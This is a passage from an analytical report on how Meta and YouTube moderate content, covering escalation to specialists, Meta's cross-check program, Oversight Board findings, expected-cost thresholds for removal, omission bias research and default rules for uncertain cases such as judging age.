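When frontline reviewers disagree, Meta can now also send the post to more reviewers until a majority agrees. Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system* describes this system, called Dynamic Multi Review. The number of reviews depends on factors such as how many people have seen the post and how much harm it could do. This is cheaper than asking a supervisor to break every tie, but it works less well when all the reviewers lack the same information, as they did with the Argentine poem.

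Disagreement among senior staff can still move a case up. According to the Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program*, a specialised group, the Early Response Team, can escalate a case if it is an "extreme edge case", poses a significant risk to the company or the community, or divides internal teams. Policy experts and local public policy, communications and legal staff then give their views. On rare occasions the team goes directly to Meta's global leadership, for instance because time is short or a government might block the service.

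People outside the company can also start an escalation. In January 2022 the Metropolitan Police, concerned about gang violence, asked Meta to review all posts containing "Secrets Not Safe", a track by the London drill rapper Chinx (OS). Meta removed an Instagram post with a clip of its music video, and the Oversight Board later overturned the removal, according to Meta's *expanding user appeals*. Meta also takes reports from "Trusted Partners", a network of more than 400 human rights defenders, researchers and organisations in 113 countries.

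A decision at the top helps other reviewers only if the company tells them about it. Klonick found that Facebook's moderators worked from a rulebook rather than reasoning directly from earlier decisions as common-law judges do. Senior staff used past cases to add rules, exceptions and examples to the rulebook. YouTube did the same. In 2007 it removed a video of Egyptian police beating a protester. The video had no title to explain what it showed. Nicole Wong, a lawyer at Google, which owns YouTube, realised the video was an important human rights document and restored it. "And then we had to create another exception to the no-violence rule", she told Klonick.

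Companies may also use escalations to find problems in earlier stages of review. TSPA describes teams of generalists who handle high-risk cases, look for the cause of the problem and suggest changes to the process. But guidance for reviewers can lag behind the cases. According to its *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*, the Oversight Board was still telling Meta in 2026 to give reviewers clearer instructions on posts that raise awareness of abuse, after reviewing two videos of sexual harassment on public transport in India and Brazil.

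### Rules reserved for headquarters

In Facebook's early years, moderators could use their own judgment about almost anything. Charlotte Willner, who worked there at the time, remembered most of her training as "Feel bad? Take it down". Her husband, Dave Willner, wrote the company's first long rulebook in 2009. He told Klonick that forty college students instructed to delete all racist speech would not agree on what was racist. He wanted rules about things a moderator could see, so a rule should ban photos of orange hats, for example, rather than photos of ugly clothes.

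Facebook lacked such rules when it trained moderators in India around 2010. The moderators' list of forbidden sexual images ended with an instruction to remove anything else that felt pornographic. Within a day or two, they were removing pictures of people kissing with open mouths.

Some posts still require judgment, and Meta leaves much of it to specialists. Any reviewer may apply most of its rules, but only specialised teams may apply those that require "additional information and/or context", such as the ban on violent threats against law enforcement officials. The same teams can make exceptions, such as the newsworthiness allowance, which Meta's experts applied to Hun Sen's speech. Another exception, the "spirit of the policy" allowance, covers posts that break a rule's wording but not its purpose.

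Meta says it has not given these decisions to larger groups of reviewers because doing so lowers quality and consistency. That is plausible, given what happened in India, but Meta offers no figures to support it.

Meta introduced the newsworthiness allowance in October 2016, after people worldwide criticized it for removing "Napalm Girl", a famous photograph of a naked child fleeing an attack during the Vietnam War. Reviewers who think a post may qualify send it to the Content Policy team, which considers whether the country is at war or holding an election, whether the post concerns politics, and whether the press is free. In one case, news outlets in Colombia shared a video of alleged police brutality with a slur audible in the background. The slur broke the hate speech rule, but Meta left the video up behind a warning screen.

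Meta's *Our approach to newsworthy content* gives the number of allowances each year, including "scaled" ones, which cover something like a phrase wherever it appears:

| June to June | Allowances | For politicians | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 68 | 13 | not given |
| 2022–23 | 69 | 9 | 17 |
| 2023–24 | 32 | 14 | 6 |
| 2024–25 | 44 | 20 | 6 |

In the latest year, Meta granted fewer than one newsworthiness allowance a week on services where people post billions of items a day. Politicians' share of these allowances rose from 13% to 45% in two years, mainly because everyone else's fell from 60 to 24. Meta says it does not presume that a politician's speech is newsworthy. The table doesn't show whether this is true, because Meta doesn't publish how many requests it refused or whose posts reached the team.

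Reserving a rule for specialists can also mean that nobody applies it. In September 2024, a Facebook user posted a video in which an AI imitation of the retired Brazilian footballer Ronaldo Nazário promoted a gambling game. The sound did not match his lips, and the link led to a different game. The Oversight Board's *AI-Manipulated Video Promoting Gambling* recounts that the post drew over 600,000 views and more than 50 user reports, but Meta sent neither the initial report nor the appeal to a human reviewer. A frontline reviewer who saw the post could not have applied the rule against impersonating a famous person to defraud people, because only a specialised team could enforce it.

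Meta told the Board that frontline reviewers in different regions might interpret "fake persona" differently. It also had to make sure that the celebrity had not endorsed the product. The Board replied that many fakes are easy to spot and that Meta could give reviewers a list of signs, such as mismatched sound. It thought Meta was probably leaving up many scams to avoid removing a few genuine endorsements, although celebrities who make these endorsements often have other protection. In August 2025, Meta confirmed in *AI-Manipulated Video Promoting Gambling* (2025) that only specialists were enforcing the rule, but said it was developing face-matching tools for reviewers and looking for ways to enforce the rule more widely.

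### Cross-check

Starting in 2013, Meta gave selected accounts a more reliable route to senior reviewers through a program now called cross-check. If software or a reviewer found that one of these accounts had broken a rule, Meta generally left the post up until other people had looked at it. Until September 2020, most employees could add names to the program's lists. By October 2021, the lists covered about 660,000 users and other entities, such as pages and groups.

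The Wall Street Journal revealed the details of Facebook's cross-check program in September 2021, using documents from Frances Haugen, a former employee. The documents included a confidential internal review from 2019, which called favouritism towards listed users "not publicly defensible". Platformer's *The real scandal inside Facebook's cross-check program* quotes its statement that, unlike everyone else, "these people can violate our standards without any consequences". After the Journal's report, Meta asked the Oversight Board for advice, which the Board published in December 2022.

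The lists included government officials, news organisations, large advertisers, people involved in major world events, and accounts that Meta had often penalised by mistake. Meta also considered how senior an executive would have to deal with an error. It had a dedicated team to enrol government officials, but no comprehensive system for finding journalists or human rights defenders. According to the Oversight Board, the United States and Canada accounted for 9% of Facebook's monthly users but 42% of the posts reviewed through the lists.

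A listed account's post could go through five reviews:

1. Software or a reviewer decided that the post broke a rule.
2. A regional team of employees and contractors, who knew the market and its languages, reviewed it.
3. The Early Response Team reviewed it. This team could apply the reserved rules and exceptions, and was the first that could remove the post.
4. The Early Response Team could review it again with policy experts, lawyers, and public policy and communications staff.
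5. Global leadership could make the final decision.

If any reviewer found no violation, the process ended and the post stayed up, so removal required every reviewer to agree. Suppose, as in the earlier example of a three-person vote, that each reviewer is right 80% of the time and judges independently. A post that broke the rules would have a 64% chance of removal after two further reviews and a 41% chance after four. A harmless post flagged by mistake would have a 4% chance of removal after two further reviews and less than a 0.2% chance after four.

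The exact numbers are unreliable because real reviewers at higher levels know more and may be influenced by the earlier findings. But every extra level makes Meta less likely to remove a harmless post and more likely to leave up a harmful one. Meta told the Board that, for cross-checked posts, it preferred the error of leaving up harmful posts because of "the perception of censorship".

Meta judged the program by its "overturn rate", the share of flagged posts that later reviewers cleared. For listed accounts, the rate ranged from 30% to 90% over about a year. Meta wanted a high rate because it took that as a sign that it was checking the right posts. But clearing a post by mistake raises the rate as much as clearing it correctly, and the Board saw no evidence that Meta measured whether the final decisions were right.

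Meta also insisted that the same rules applied to everyone. The Board called such statements misleading because most users' posts never reached a reviewer who could apply all the rules. Cross-check sent such reviewers only about one in 10,000 of the posts that Meta identified as breaking a rule.

### The delays and what Meta changed

Meta's target for the regional team was between 12 and 120 hours, depending on how serious the violation was. But a final decision on a listed account's post took more than five days on average, and about 12 days in the United States and 17 in Afghanistan and Syria. One post took 222 days. Meta said that people mostly see a post while it is fresh, so many of these decisions came after most of the audience had seen the post.

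The Brazilian footballer Neymar posted a video containing intimate images of another person without their consent. It stayed up for more than a day and drew 56 million views. Meta blamed the delay on a backlog. It then removed the video but didn't disable his account, although it told the Oversight Board that disabling the account was the normal penalty.

By early 2022 Meta had extended cross-check to ordinary users. An algorithm chose flagged posts for a second review based on the chance that the first decision was wrong, the severity of the penalty, the expected audience and other factors. Human reviewers cleared 70% to 80% of the posts they checked. But the regional teams had to review listed accounts first, and if nobody reviewed an ordinary user's post within two to four days, Meta applied the original penalty. Because there were too few reviewers, some celebrities' violations stayed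 online while Meta removed ordinary users' posts, many of them probably harmless.

The Oversight Board made 32 recommendations. It asked Meta to separate accounts that mattered for human rights from those that mattered for business, so that journalists would not compete with advertisers for reviewers' time. It also asked Meta to clear the backlog, hide or remove severe violations during review, and publicly mark the accounts of officials, candidates and business partners on the lists.

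Meta agreed to clear the backlog and not to delay action on severe violations, and said it already removed the most extreme ones immediately. It promised to separate human rights accounts from business accounts "wherever possible", but argued that some belonged in both groups. It refused to mark accounts because that could make them targets, or to let people apply for the lists because bad actors could exploit the process. Meta rejected five recommendations outright, according to The Verge's *Facebook meta cross check program oversight board response*.

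By mid-2023 Meta reported that it had cleared the backlog for listed accounts. According to the Oversight Board's *Q2 2023 Transparency Report* (2023), the resolution time for 90% of the cases created in the first half of that year was 96% lower than in the previous six months, a drop that would turn five days into about five hours. The figure excludes the other 10% of cases, which could include all the slowest ones. Meta also made a 55% cut to a separate list of "technical corrections", which automatically exempted accounts from penalties under particular rules.

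Meta's cross-check lists still exist under another name. Users can ask Meta not to list them, but it won't confirm whether they were ever listed. In March 2025 the cross-check teams asked the Oversight Board how to cover more users. Turner (2025) reports in *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that one result was more money for Dynamic Multi Review, while the most specialised reviewers continued to handle sensitive posts about activism and journalism.

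### A rap song at YouTube

Specialists are most useful when a frontline reviewer can't understand a post without them. YouTube had such a case after the Israeli duo Ness Ve Stilla released "HarbuDarbu", a Hebrew rap song about the war that followed Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. The title is slang for unleashing hell on an enemy. In July 2024, WIRED reported on a dispute inside YouTube over the song, and Ghermezian summarises its findings in *YouTube Rules Not to Remove Anti-Hamas, Israeli Song Despite Protests*.

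Critics, including some YouTube employees, argued that the song was hate speech because it incited violence and genocide against all Palestinians. They also considered its attacks on the model Bella Hadid, the singer Dua Lipa and the media personality Mia Khalifa, who had all accused Israel of genocide, to be harassment. The song can also be read as being about Hamas and its allies, because it names leaders of Hamas and Hezbollah and promises punishment for everyone who planned, supported or carried out the attack.

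YouTube's trust and safety team consulted executives and studied experts' interpretations of the song's lyrics and slang. Management decided that the song's target was Hamas, partly because an opening line mentions rats coming out of tunnels, which Hamas uses in its military operations. The United States designates Hamas a terrorist organisation, and YouTube's policies allow hateful speech about such groups. Executives also decided that the lines about three women were not harassment. The song stayed up and has drawn more than 25 million views.

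The experts could explain the slang, but that didn't settle the case. A line about tunnels is good evidence that part of the song is about Hamas, but it doesn't show whom the rest is about. Ghermezian reads the song's phrase "Children of Amalek" as a description of Hamas supporters. But in the Bible, God orders the Israelites to destroy the Amalekites, including their children, so a listener could reasonably hear a threat against a whole people. YouTube's executives had to choose between these readings, and other executives might have chosen differently with the same advice.

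Employees told WIRED that YouTube moderated content about the war inconsistently and with bias. Jack Malon, a YouTube spokesperson, denied that it applied its policies differently depending on religion or ethnicity. He said YouTube had removed tens of thousands of videos since the conflict began, and that "some of these are tough calls". The number of removals doesn't show whether YouTube's choices of what to remove were consistent and unbiased. Testing that would require comparing its decision on the song with decisions on similar songs about Israelis, preferably without telling the reviewers which side had made them.

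### When escalation is worth it

Specialists see only the cases that reviewers escalate. There is little public evidence that companies punish reviewers simply for escalating, but a demanding quota can discourage it. The Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure mentions a moderator in the Philippines who had to review 25,000 pictures a day. In an eight-hour shift, that leaves little more than a second per picture, which is too short to write a note to a specialist. The moderators in Phoenix who said their managers discouraged questions to Facebook had another reason to decide for themselves. Companies do need to limit escalation, because reviewers who escalate every doubt would fill the specialists' queue with easy cases.

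Software can shorten that queue. Since 2025 Meta has used language models to take posts out of review when the models classify them with high confidence as breaking no rule, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025). This gives reviewers more time for hard cases, though a post that the models wrongly clear may never reach someone who could escalate it.

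A long wait can change which decision is right. In May 2023, a Facebook user posted a video of people trying to break into a cell at a Haitian police station to reach a suspected gang member, while someone called for a lynching. A Trusted Partner reported it 11 days later, and Meta took another eight days to assess the danger and remove it. According to Meta's *measuring performance*, the Oversight Board agreed that the video broke the incitement rule but concluded that Meta should have left it up as newsworthy because so much time had passed. By then, removal could do little to protect the man in the cell.

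Information can also get lost on the way up. Because Meta's moderators don't have to record their reasons, a specialist may know that a reviewer saw praise of terrorism without knowing which words the reviewer meant. In 2022 the Early Response Team also lacked language and regional expertise and relied on the regional team for translations and background, so the people with the most authority over a post could be less able to read it than the reviewers below them. Meta has since promised to use reviewers who know the language and region "wherever possible", but warned that this may slow some decisions.

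The case for expertise rests partly on studies of other professions. Klonick cites experiments in which Dan Kahan, a law professor, gave judges, lawyers, law students and members of the public legal problems designed to provoke their political biases. The judges largely agreed with one another, and the lawyers did too, to a lesser degree. The students and the public tended to follow their politics. Klonick takes this as support for Facebook's belief that training can teach moderators to apply rules neutrally. But judges have years of practice within a shared legal tradition, and a few weeks of training at a call centre may not have the same effect. The experiments are better evidence for sending politically charged posts to experienced specialists.

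Some outsiders defend extra review even for listed accounts. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, told the Oversight Board that a system like cross-check was valuable and arguably necessary to supplement automated review, but needed far more transparency. According to Meta's own figures, reviewers cleared 70% to 80% of the flagged posts that the algorithm picked from all users, but at times only 30% of those from listed accounts. If the reviewers were usually right, Meta could have prevented more wrongful removals in those periods by moving some of their time from listed accounts to the algorithm's queue.

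## What happens when doubt remains: default rules

Escalation doesn't always end the doubt. A specialist might read the whole account of the user who wrote about burning down the town hall and still not know whether it was a joke, and most doubtful posts never reach a specialist. For these cases, companies have default rules that fix the outcome, such as "leave it up if unsure". Whoever writes the rule weighs the risk of removing a harmless post against the risk of leaving up a harmful one, so the reviewer doesn't have to.

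### The action threshold

Let *p* be the probability that a post breaks the rules, *F* the cost of a false positive and *M* the cost of a false negative. If the company removes the post, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. If it leaves the post up, the expected cost is *pM*. Removal is better when

$$pM>(1-p)F,\quad\text{or}\quad p>\frac{F}{F+M}$$

The fraction on the right is the action threshold. If missing a violation is nine times as bad as removing a harmless post, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If the two errors are equally bad, it is 50%. In the earlier example, the chance of a violation after a two-to-one vote was 31%, so the company should remove the post if its threshold is 10% and leave it up if its threshold is 50%.

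The formula also works backwards. A company that acts only above a certain probability behaves as if it had put a price on each error:

| The company acts only above | Implied costs |
|---|---|
| 10% | A miss is 9 times as bad as a wrongful action |
| 50% | The two errors are equally bad |
| 80% | A wrongful action is 4 times as bad as a miss |
| 95% | A wrongful action is 19 times as bad as a miss |

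The rule "When unsure, do nothing" sets no threshold for how sure a reviewer must be to remove a post, so two reviewers can both follow it and reach different decisions. One may leave a post up despite being 80% sure it violates policy, which makes sense only if a wrongful removal is at least four times as bad as leaving up a violating post. Another may remove the same post when only 60% sure.

The harm from each kind of error is harder to estimate than the algebra suggests. In 2017 The Guardian obtained thousands of pages of Facebook's guidelines for moderators. According to *Facebook’s Content Screening Guidelines Leaked* (Morris, 2017), moderators were told that people often threaten violence in "facetious and unserious ways", and that the main aim was to prevent real harm. They were to leave up remarks such as "Little girl needs to keep to herself before daddy breaks her face". If one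 such remark in a thousand came before an assault, removal would be worthwhile if a miss were more than 999 times as bad as a wrongful deletion. An assault on a child might well be that much worse. But deleting the post might not stop the assault, and *M* should include only the harm that deletion would prevent.

Companies also have options between removing a post and leaving it alone, such as a warning screen. Suppose removing a harmless post or leaving up a harmful one causes a loss of 10 units. A screen causes a loss of 2 units if the post is harmless and 4 if it is harmful. If *p* is the probability that the post is harmful, the expected loss is 10*p* for doing nothing, 2(1 − *p*) + 4*p* for the screen, and 10(1 − *p*) for removal. The screen has the lowest expected loss when *p* is between 25% and 67%, which makes it a useful option when a reviewer is in doubt.

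### When Meta's reviewers can't tell a person's age

US law requires technology companies to report "apparent" child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a clearinghouse that decides whether to pass reports to the police. The law doesn't define "apparent", so moderators have to decide what to do with a sexual image of someone who might be 16 or 20.

Meta told moderators at Accenture, one of its contractors, to "err on the side of an adult" when they were uncertain of someone's age. The New York Times' *Adults or Sexually Abused Minors?* (2022) quotes the instruction from a training document, and Antigone Davis, Meta's head of safety, confirmed the policy to the newspaper. Anirudh Krishna, a law student, had disclosed the policy a year earlier in the California Law Review. Krishna wrote that some Accenture moderators disagreed with the practice,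 which they called "bumping up" adolescents to young adults.

Four former moderators told The New York Times that every day they saw sexual images to which the policy applied. They said they could get poor performance reviews for making too many reports that Meta's policy didn't support. One recalled being told that a blurry patch in an image could be pubic hair, so the person had to count as a young adult. "We eventually just didn't bring things up anymore," he said.

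The moderators' method for judging age added to the problem. The training document told them to consider the Tanner stages, a description of the phases of puberty that the British paediatrician James Tanner developed in the 1960s. In a 1998 letter, Tanner and Arlan Rosenbloom called using the stages to estimate age in abuse imagery "wholly illegitimate". Rosenbloom said that a child of 13 or 14 could be "fully developed" on the scale. Some Black and Hispanic children enter puberty earlier than white children, so the default is more likely to count them as adults. Davis replied that the scale was widely used in the industry and was only one factor, and that Meta was looking for alternatives.

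Davis defended the default by saying that a false report could have "life-changing" consequences for the user. The law protects companies that report abuse, but she thought it was unclear whether it would protect Meta if the report was wrong. She also said that a flood of useless reports would burden the people who investigate them. The number of reports had grown from about 100,000 in 2009 to many millions, and in 2019 The New York Times found that the FBI could manage its share only by focusing on infants and toddlers.

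The people who handle the reports mostly rejected this last argument. Yiota Souras, the clearinghouse's general counsel, said that its caseload "can't be at play here" and that companies should always report an image that might involve a child. Dana Miller, who commanded a police task force in Wisconsin, pointed out that a company can't know whether its report would help an existing investigation. The legal argument has more support. Paul Ohm, a former prosecutor who teaches at Georgetown Law, found no court that had come close to saying how to balance the risks, and didn't think it unreasonable for lawyers to favour privacy.

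In The Independent's *Facebook could be letting inappropriate pictures of children through moderation, report alleges*, a Meta spokesperson says the company sends the clearinghouse more material than all other tech platforms combined "because we are the most aggressive". Meta made nearly 27 million reports in 2021, but it could send millions of reports about obvious cases and still miss most of the doubtful ones.

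Suppose a moderator thinks there is a 40% chance that the person in a sexual image is a child. Not reporting the image makes sense only if wrongly reporting an adult is at least two-thirds as bad as failing to report a child's abuse. Few people would accept that, especially since the clearinghouse can dismiss a mistaken report before it reaches the police. Apple, Snap and TikTok told The New York Times that, unlike Meta, they report any sexual image in which the person's age is in question.

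A few years earlier, Facebook had also described its own default as the opposite. At a 2019 policy forum, a meeting to discuss rule changes, its staff considered whether to allow nudity that is part of a culture, as in the Brazilian photographer Sebastião Salgado's pictures of naked Indigenous people. Someone asked about age, and according to Facebook's published notes, the answer was that when it is hard to tell, "we always err on the side of assuming the person is a minor".

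The two defaults may govern different actions. The 2019 discussion was about which nude images could stay on the site, while the 2022 reporting was about which images Meta sent to the clearinghouse. Engadget notes that Facebook may remove a sexual image of an adult for breaking its rules, but doesn't report it to outside authorities. A moderator could therefore delete an explicit image of someone of uncertain age under either default, and only the decision to report it would depend on the person's age.

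This explanation is plausible but doesn't resolve every conflict. The quoted instruction is about judging age and doesn't mention reporting. If a moderator recorded a single age for both purposes, "bumping up" a teenager could also make a photograph eligible for an exception meant for adult nudity, such as the one for breastfeeding. The 2019 answer was supposed to prevent that. Facebook may also have changed its policy in the three years between the documents.

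### Half a video at YouTube

In December 2024 YouTube changed its default for videos it considers in the public interest, including debates about elections, race, gender, abortion and immigration. Previously it had removed such a video if a quarter of its content broke the rules. From 18 December, moderators were to allow up to half. They were also to err against restricting a video when its "freedom of expression value may outweigh harm risk". YouTube encouraged them to take videos they had doubts about to their superiors rather than remove them. YouTube didn't announce these changes. The New York Times learned of them from training material, and its article also appeared in The Star as *YouTube loosens rules guiding the moderation of videos* (2025).

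The change from a quarter to a half sets how much rule-breaking YouTube tolerates when nobody doubts that the rules have been broken, so it isn't an action threshold in the sense above. It also allows more rule-breaking in longer videos, since half of a three-hour podcast is 90 minutes and half of a three-minute clip is 90 seconds. The default rule is the instruction about superiors. A moderator can leave a doubtful video up on their own but needs a more senior person to take it down, so delay or fatigue makes the video more likely to stay up.

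The training material gave examples of videos that YouTube had decided to keep. One, titled "RFK Jr. Delivers SLEDGEHAMMER Blows to Gene-Altering JABS", wrongly claimed that Covid vaccines alter people's genes. YouTube judged it newsworthy because it covered recent actions by the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. YouTube also thought the risk of harm was low because the video's creator didn't explicitly advise against vaccination. The video later disappeared from YouTube for unknown reasons.

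In another video, a South Korean commentator imagined the country's former president, Yoon Suk Yeol, upside down in a guillotine. Most of the video, which ran for more than three hours, discussed Yoon's impeachment and arrest, and YouTube considered the execution "not feasible". A third video, 43 minutes long, contained a slur about a transgender person, and YouTube counted one violation. These two videos would presumably have passed the old test too, since a single remark doesn't fill a quarter of a long video. They show how YouTube applied its exception, but they are little help in judging the effect of raising the limit to a half.

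In Engadget's *YouTube now allows more harmful misinformation on its platform*, YouTube spokesperson Nicole Bell said the exceptions were long-standing and applied to a small fraction of videos. Without them, she said, YouTube might remove an hours-long news podcast over one short clip of violence. This is a good reason to have an exception, but it doesn't explain why a quarter was too strict. YouTube removed 192,586 videos for hate and abuse in the first three months of 2025, 22% more than a year earlier. The figure covers all videos, and users may have uploaded more hateful ones, so we can't tell from it how the new default worked.

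### How sure Meta wants to be

Meta publicly raised its threshold for removing content. In January 2025 it announced that it would allow more speech and make fewer mistakes, and by the end of March it had halved its wrongful removals in the United States compared with the last quarter of 2024. R Street Institute's *Meta's bet on decentralized moderation could be working* quotes Meta as saying that a main reason was "requiring more confidence that content violates our policies before we remove it". Meta had also switched off some automated systems that were removing too much.

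A higher threshold should reduce correct removals as well as wrong ones. Meta took down 3.4 million pieces of hateful content worldwide in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.4 million a year earlier, according to EMARKETER. Its actions against bullying and harassment fell from 7.9 million to 5.1 million. Meta had also changed what its rules allowed, so the numbers may have fallen partly because some posts no longer broke them. Meta said the amount of violating content was largely unchanged in most areas.

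If removals and mistaken removals both fall by half, the company's removals are no more accurate than before. Checking accuracy requires the share of removals that were correct, which Meta calls precision and first published later that year. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. For the first half of 2026, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram.

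Meta also describes its mistakes as a share of everything people post, which makes them sound rarer. It wrongly removed less than 0.1% of content in the third quarter of 2025. But users posted hundreds of billions of items in those three months, and 0.1% of 100 billion is 100 million.

Meta's 91% precision is an average across all the posts it removes. The threshold is the minimum certainty Meta requires to remove a post, and it could be far lower. For example, if Meta were 99% sure of half of its removals and 83% sure of the other half, the average would still be 91%.

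Precision also leaves out false negatives. For these, Meta estimates prevalence, the share of content views or samples that contain violations, by having reviewers label a sample of posts. Prevalence of nudity, graphic violence and, on Facebook, bullying rose in the third quarter of 2025. Meta attributed most of the rise to better reviewer training, which changed how reviewers labelled the samples. In the first half of 2026 graphic violence rose again, from about 0.15% to 0.20% on Facebook, which Meta attributed to world events. Both explanations are plausible, but they make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a higher threshold lets more harm through.

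Meta's threshold for banning advertisers is one of the few whose value has leaked. Meta banned advertisers only if its software was at least 95% certain that they were committing fraud, according to a November 2025 investigation by Jeff Horwitz based on internal documents (included in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*). That threshold implies that Meta was treating a wrongful ban as 19 times as bad as letting a fraudster continue, because 95% is 19 times 5%.

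Below 95%, Meta charged suspected fraudsters more to win auctions for ad space, so that users would see fewer of their ads. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said that in tests of these "penalty bids", scam reports fell and advertising revenue declined slightly. This is a sensible middle option, except that Meta also earned more from each scam ad that still won its auction.

Meta also weighed its own lost revenue. Under a February 2025 document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost more than 0.15% of the company's revenue, or about $135 million over six months. Stone said that the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, and that the documents gave a selective picture. A company loses revenue when it wrongly bans an advertiser, but scam victims bear most of the cost when it wrongly approves one. A company that counts only its own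 losses will therefore set a higher threshold for banning advertisers than one that counts everyone's.

### Omission bias

People often judge harm from action more severely than equal harm from inaction, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. This inflates *F* in the formula. If a miss is nine times as bad as a wrongful removal, but the wrongful removal feels three times as bad as it is, a reviewer will act when the probability of a violation reaches 25% instead of 10%.

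Much of the early evidence came from questions about vaccines. *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (Ritov, Baron and Sunstein, 2000) describes experiments in which people considered a hypothetical child and a vaccine that could itself kill. They were reluctant to vaccinate even when the disease was much more likely to kill the child than the vaccine was. They became more reluctant when told that the vaccine killed only children in a particular risk group, although the overall risk was the same and no test could show whether the child belonged to the group. A reviewer who knows that a user's other messages exist but can't open them is in a similar position, and may feel that the missing facts are a reason to wait even if they will never arrive.

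Vaccines are complicated and people have strong opinions about them, so in 1991 Mark Spranca, Elisa Minsk and Jonathan Baron used simpler stories. In one, a tennis player named John is about to face a better player, Ivan, in a final, and knows that Ivan is allergic to the cayenne pepper in the house salad dressing. In some versions John recommends the dressing, and in another Ivan orders it unprompted and John says nothing. When 57 participants compared the versions, many rated John's recommendation and his silence the same, but those who saw a difference tended to think the recommendation was worse.

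In *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) repeated the experiment with 313 Americans recruited online. This time each participant read only one version of a story, so nobody could adjust one answer to match another. Participants who read that John recommended the dressing rated him more immoral than those who read that he kept quiet, by 0.45 standard deviations. The difference was 0.47 in a second story, about a witness who either lies to the police or tells them nothing. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random participant who read about the act would give a harsher rating than one who read about the omission roughly 62% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

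Earlier research had found that people expect more regret after a harmful act than after a harmful failure to act, but Jamison and colleagues found that participants attributed more regret to the characters who had done nothing. The researchers suggest that participants may have imagined John regretting that he hadn't done more to win. A reviewer's situation is very different from John's, because John wants Ivan to fall ill, while a reviewer presumably wants neither to silence an innocent user nor to miss a threat.

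Judging someone else's inaction is also different from choosing inaction. Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, asked 103 students and 192 other adults what they would do if the vaccine and the disease carried equal risks. A clear majority in both groups chose to vaccinate. Their choices depended more on which bad outcome they expected to regret, which led some to vaccinate and others to refuse. Connolly and Reb argued that the measures in earlier studies had overstated people's opposition to vaccination, and found no convincing evidence of a general omission bias in these decisions. Jiménez, Mesoudi and Tehrani (2020), in *Experimental Test for the Omission and Confirmation Biases as Applied to Vaccination*, found no effect of either bias on how people perceive and remember vaccine information.

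*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), a meta-analysis of 49 effects from 21 samples, found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.14 to 0.77. The effect was larger for moral judgments and blame than for decisions. Some tests suggested that journals had favored positive results, but the effect survived most corrections for this. There were also signs that the effect varied with a person's responsibility for the outcome, but there were too few studies to settle this. For trust and safety, this is the most important question, because the reviewer's job is to prevent harm.

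Fear of blame may explain inaction better than instinct does. *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains* reports that participants gave shorter prison sentences for omissions than for acts in eleven of twelve offences. A person who expects others to judge this way has a reason to do nothing. *Is there an omission effect in prosocial behavior?* found no omission effect in its participants' own choices, but describes an earlier experiment by DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban in which people dividing money let a selfish default stand more often when someone else could punish them.

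An auditor has some of that power over a reviewer. But audits can also catch posts that a reviewer wrongly left up, so doing nothing isn't always safe for the reviewer. It may have been safe at Accenture, if the moderators are right that Meta penalised too many reports.

A company could use a set of doubtful posts to test its reviewers for omission bias. Half of the reviewers would see each post as live and decide whether to remove it. The other half would see the same post as already removed and decide whether to restore it. Reviewers who value free expression should want the post up in either case, while reviewers with omission bias should leave it as they found it.

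### Other reasons to do nothing

A user who wrongly loses an account knows it and can appeal, but someone who is never warned about a dangerous neighbour has no decision to appeal. A company that learns about its mistakes from complaints will therefore tend to hear more about false positives than about missed threats, and may raise its threshold for acting until the complaints stop.

But companies also ignore false negatives that people do report. Meta's safety staff estimated in 2023 that Facebook and Instagram users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these. Horwitz describes a hacker who took over the account of a Royal Canadian Air Force recruiter and used it to promote a cryptocurrency scam. The recruiter estimated that Meta received more than 100 reports about the account. A former colleague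 who trusted it lost C$40,000. Meta had the reports but lacked either the staff or the will to act on them.

Workload is harder to assess as an explanation because it can favour either outcome. When reviewers run out of time, reported posts they haven't checked stay up, and removals stand if the appeals haven't been read. According to CYRILLA, the newspaper post about the Taliban stayed down partly because software ranked other posts higher and the reviewers never got to it.

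YouTube and Meta say they made their recent changes out of a commitment to free expression. That is a respectable reason, because a company that removes political speech whenever it has doubts will remove a lot of legitimate argument. YouTube had earlier taken down recordings of local council meetings for medical misinformation. Critics suspect other motives, since both companies changed their rules after Donald Trump won the 2024 election and Republicans had long accused them of censorship. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, told The New York Times that the changes were about cutting costs and keeping users engaged. But financial incentives can also favour removal, as when YouTube policed its videos strictly for years to keep the site safe for advertisers.

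The motives are hard to separate because they can all produce the same threshold. A company that sincerely considers a wrongful removal four times as bad as a miss will remove a post only when it is at least 80% sure the post breaks the rules. A company that considers the two errors equally bad can settle on the same threshold because it fears a senator's complaint about a removal.

### Defaults that favour removal

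Many default rules favour action, which suggests that companies have no general bias towards inaction. In its 2019 answer on nudity, Facebook presumed that a person of uncertain age was a minor, and Apple, Snap and TikTok report images that Meta's moderators were told to let pass. The bots in the Reddit logs removed comments first and left human moderators to restore the harmless ones.

Companies also lower their thresholds in a crisis. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, Meta temporarily let its software remove posts at lower levels of confidence. The software removed an Instagram video of dead and injured people, including children, near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza, then rejected the user's appeal without human review. Meta restored the video with a warning screen after the Oversight Board took up the case. A lower threshold can be reasonable when posts may incite further attacks,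 because *M* is larger. But evidence about a war is also more valuable during the war, which makes *F* larger too.

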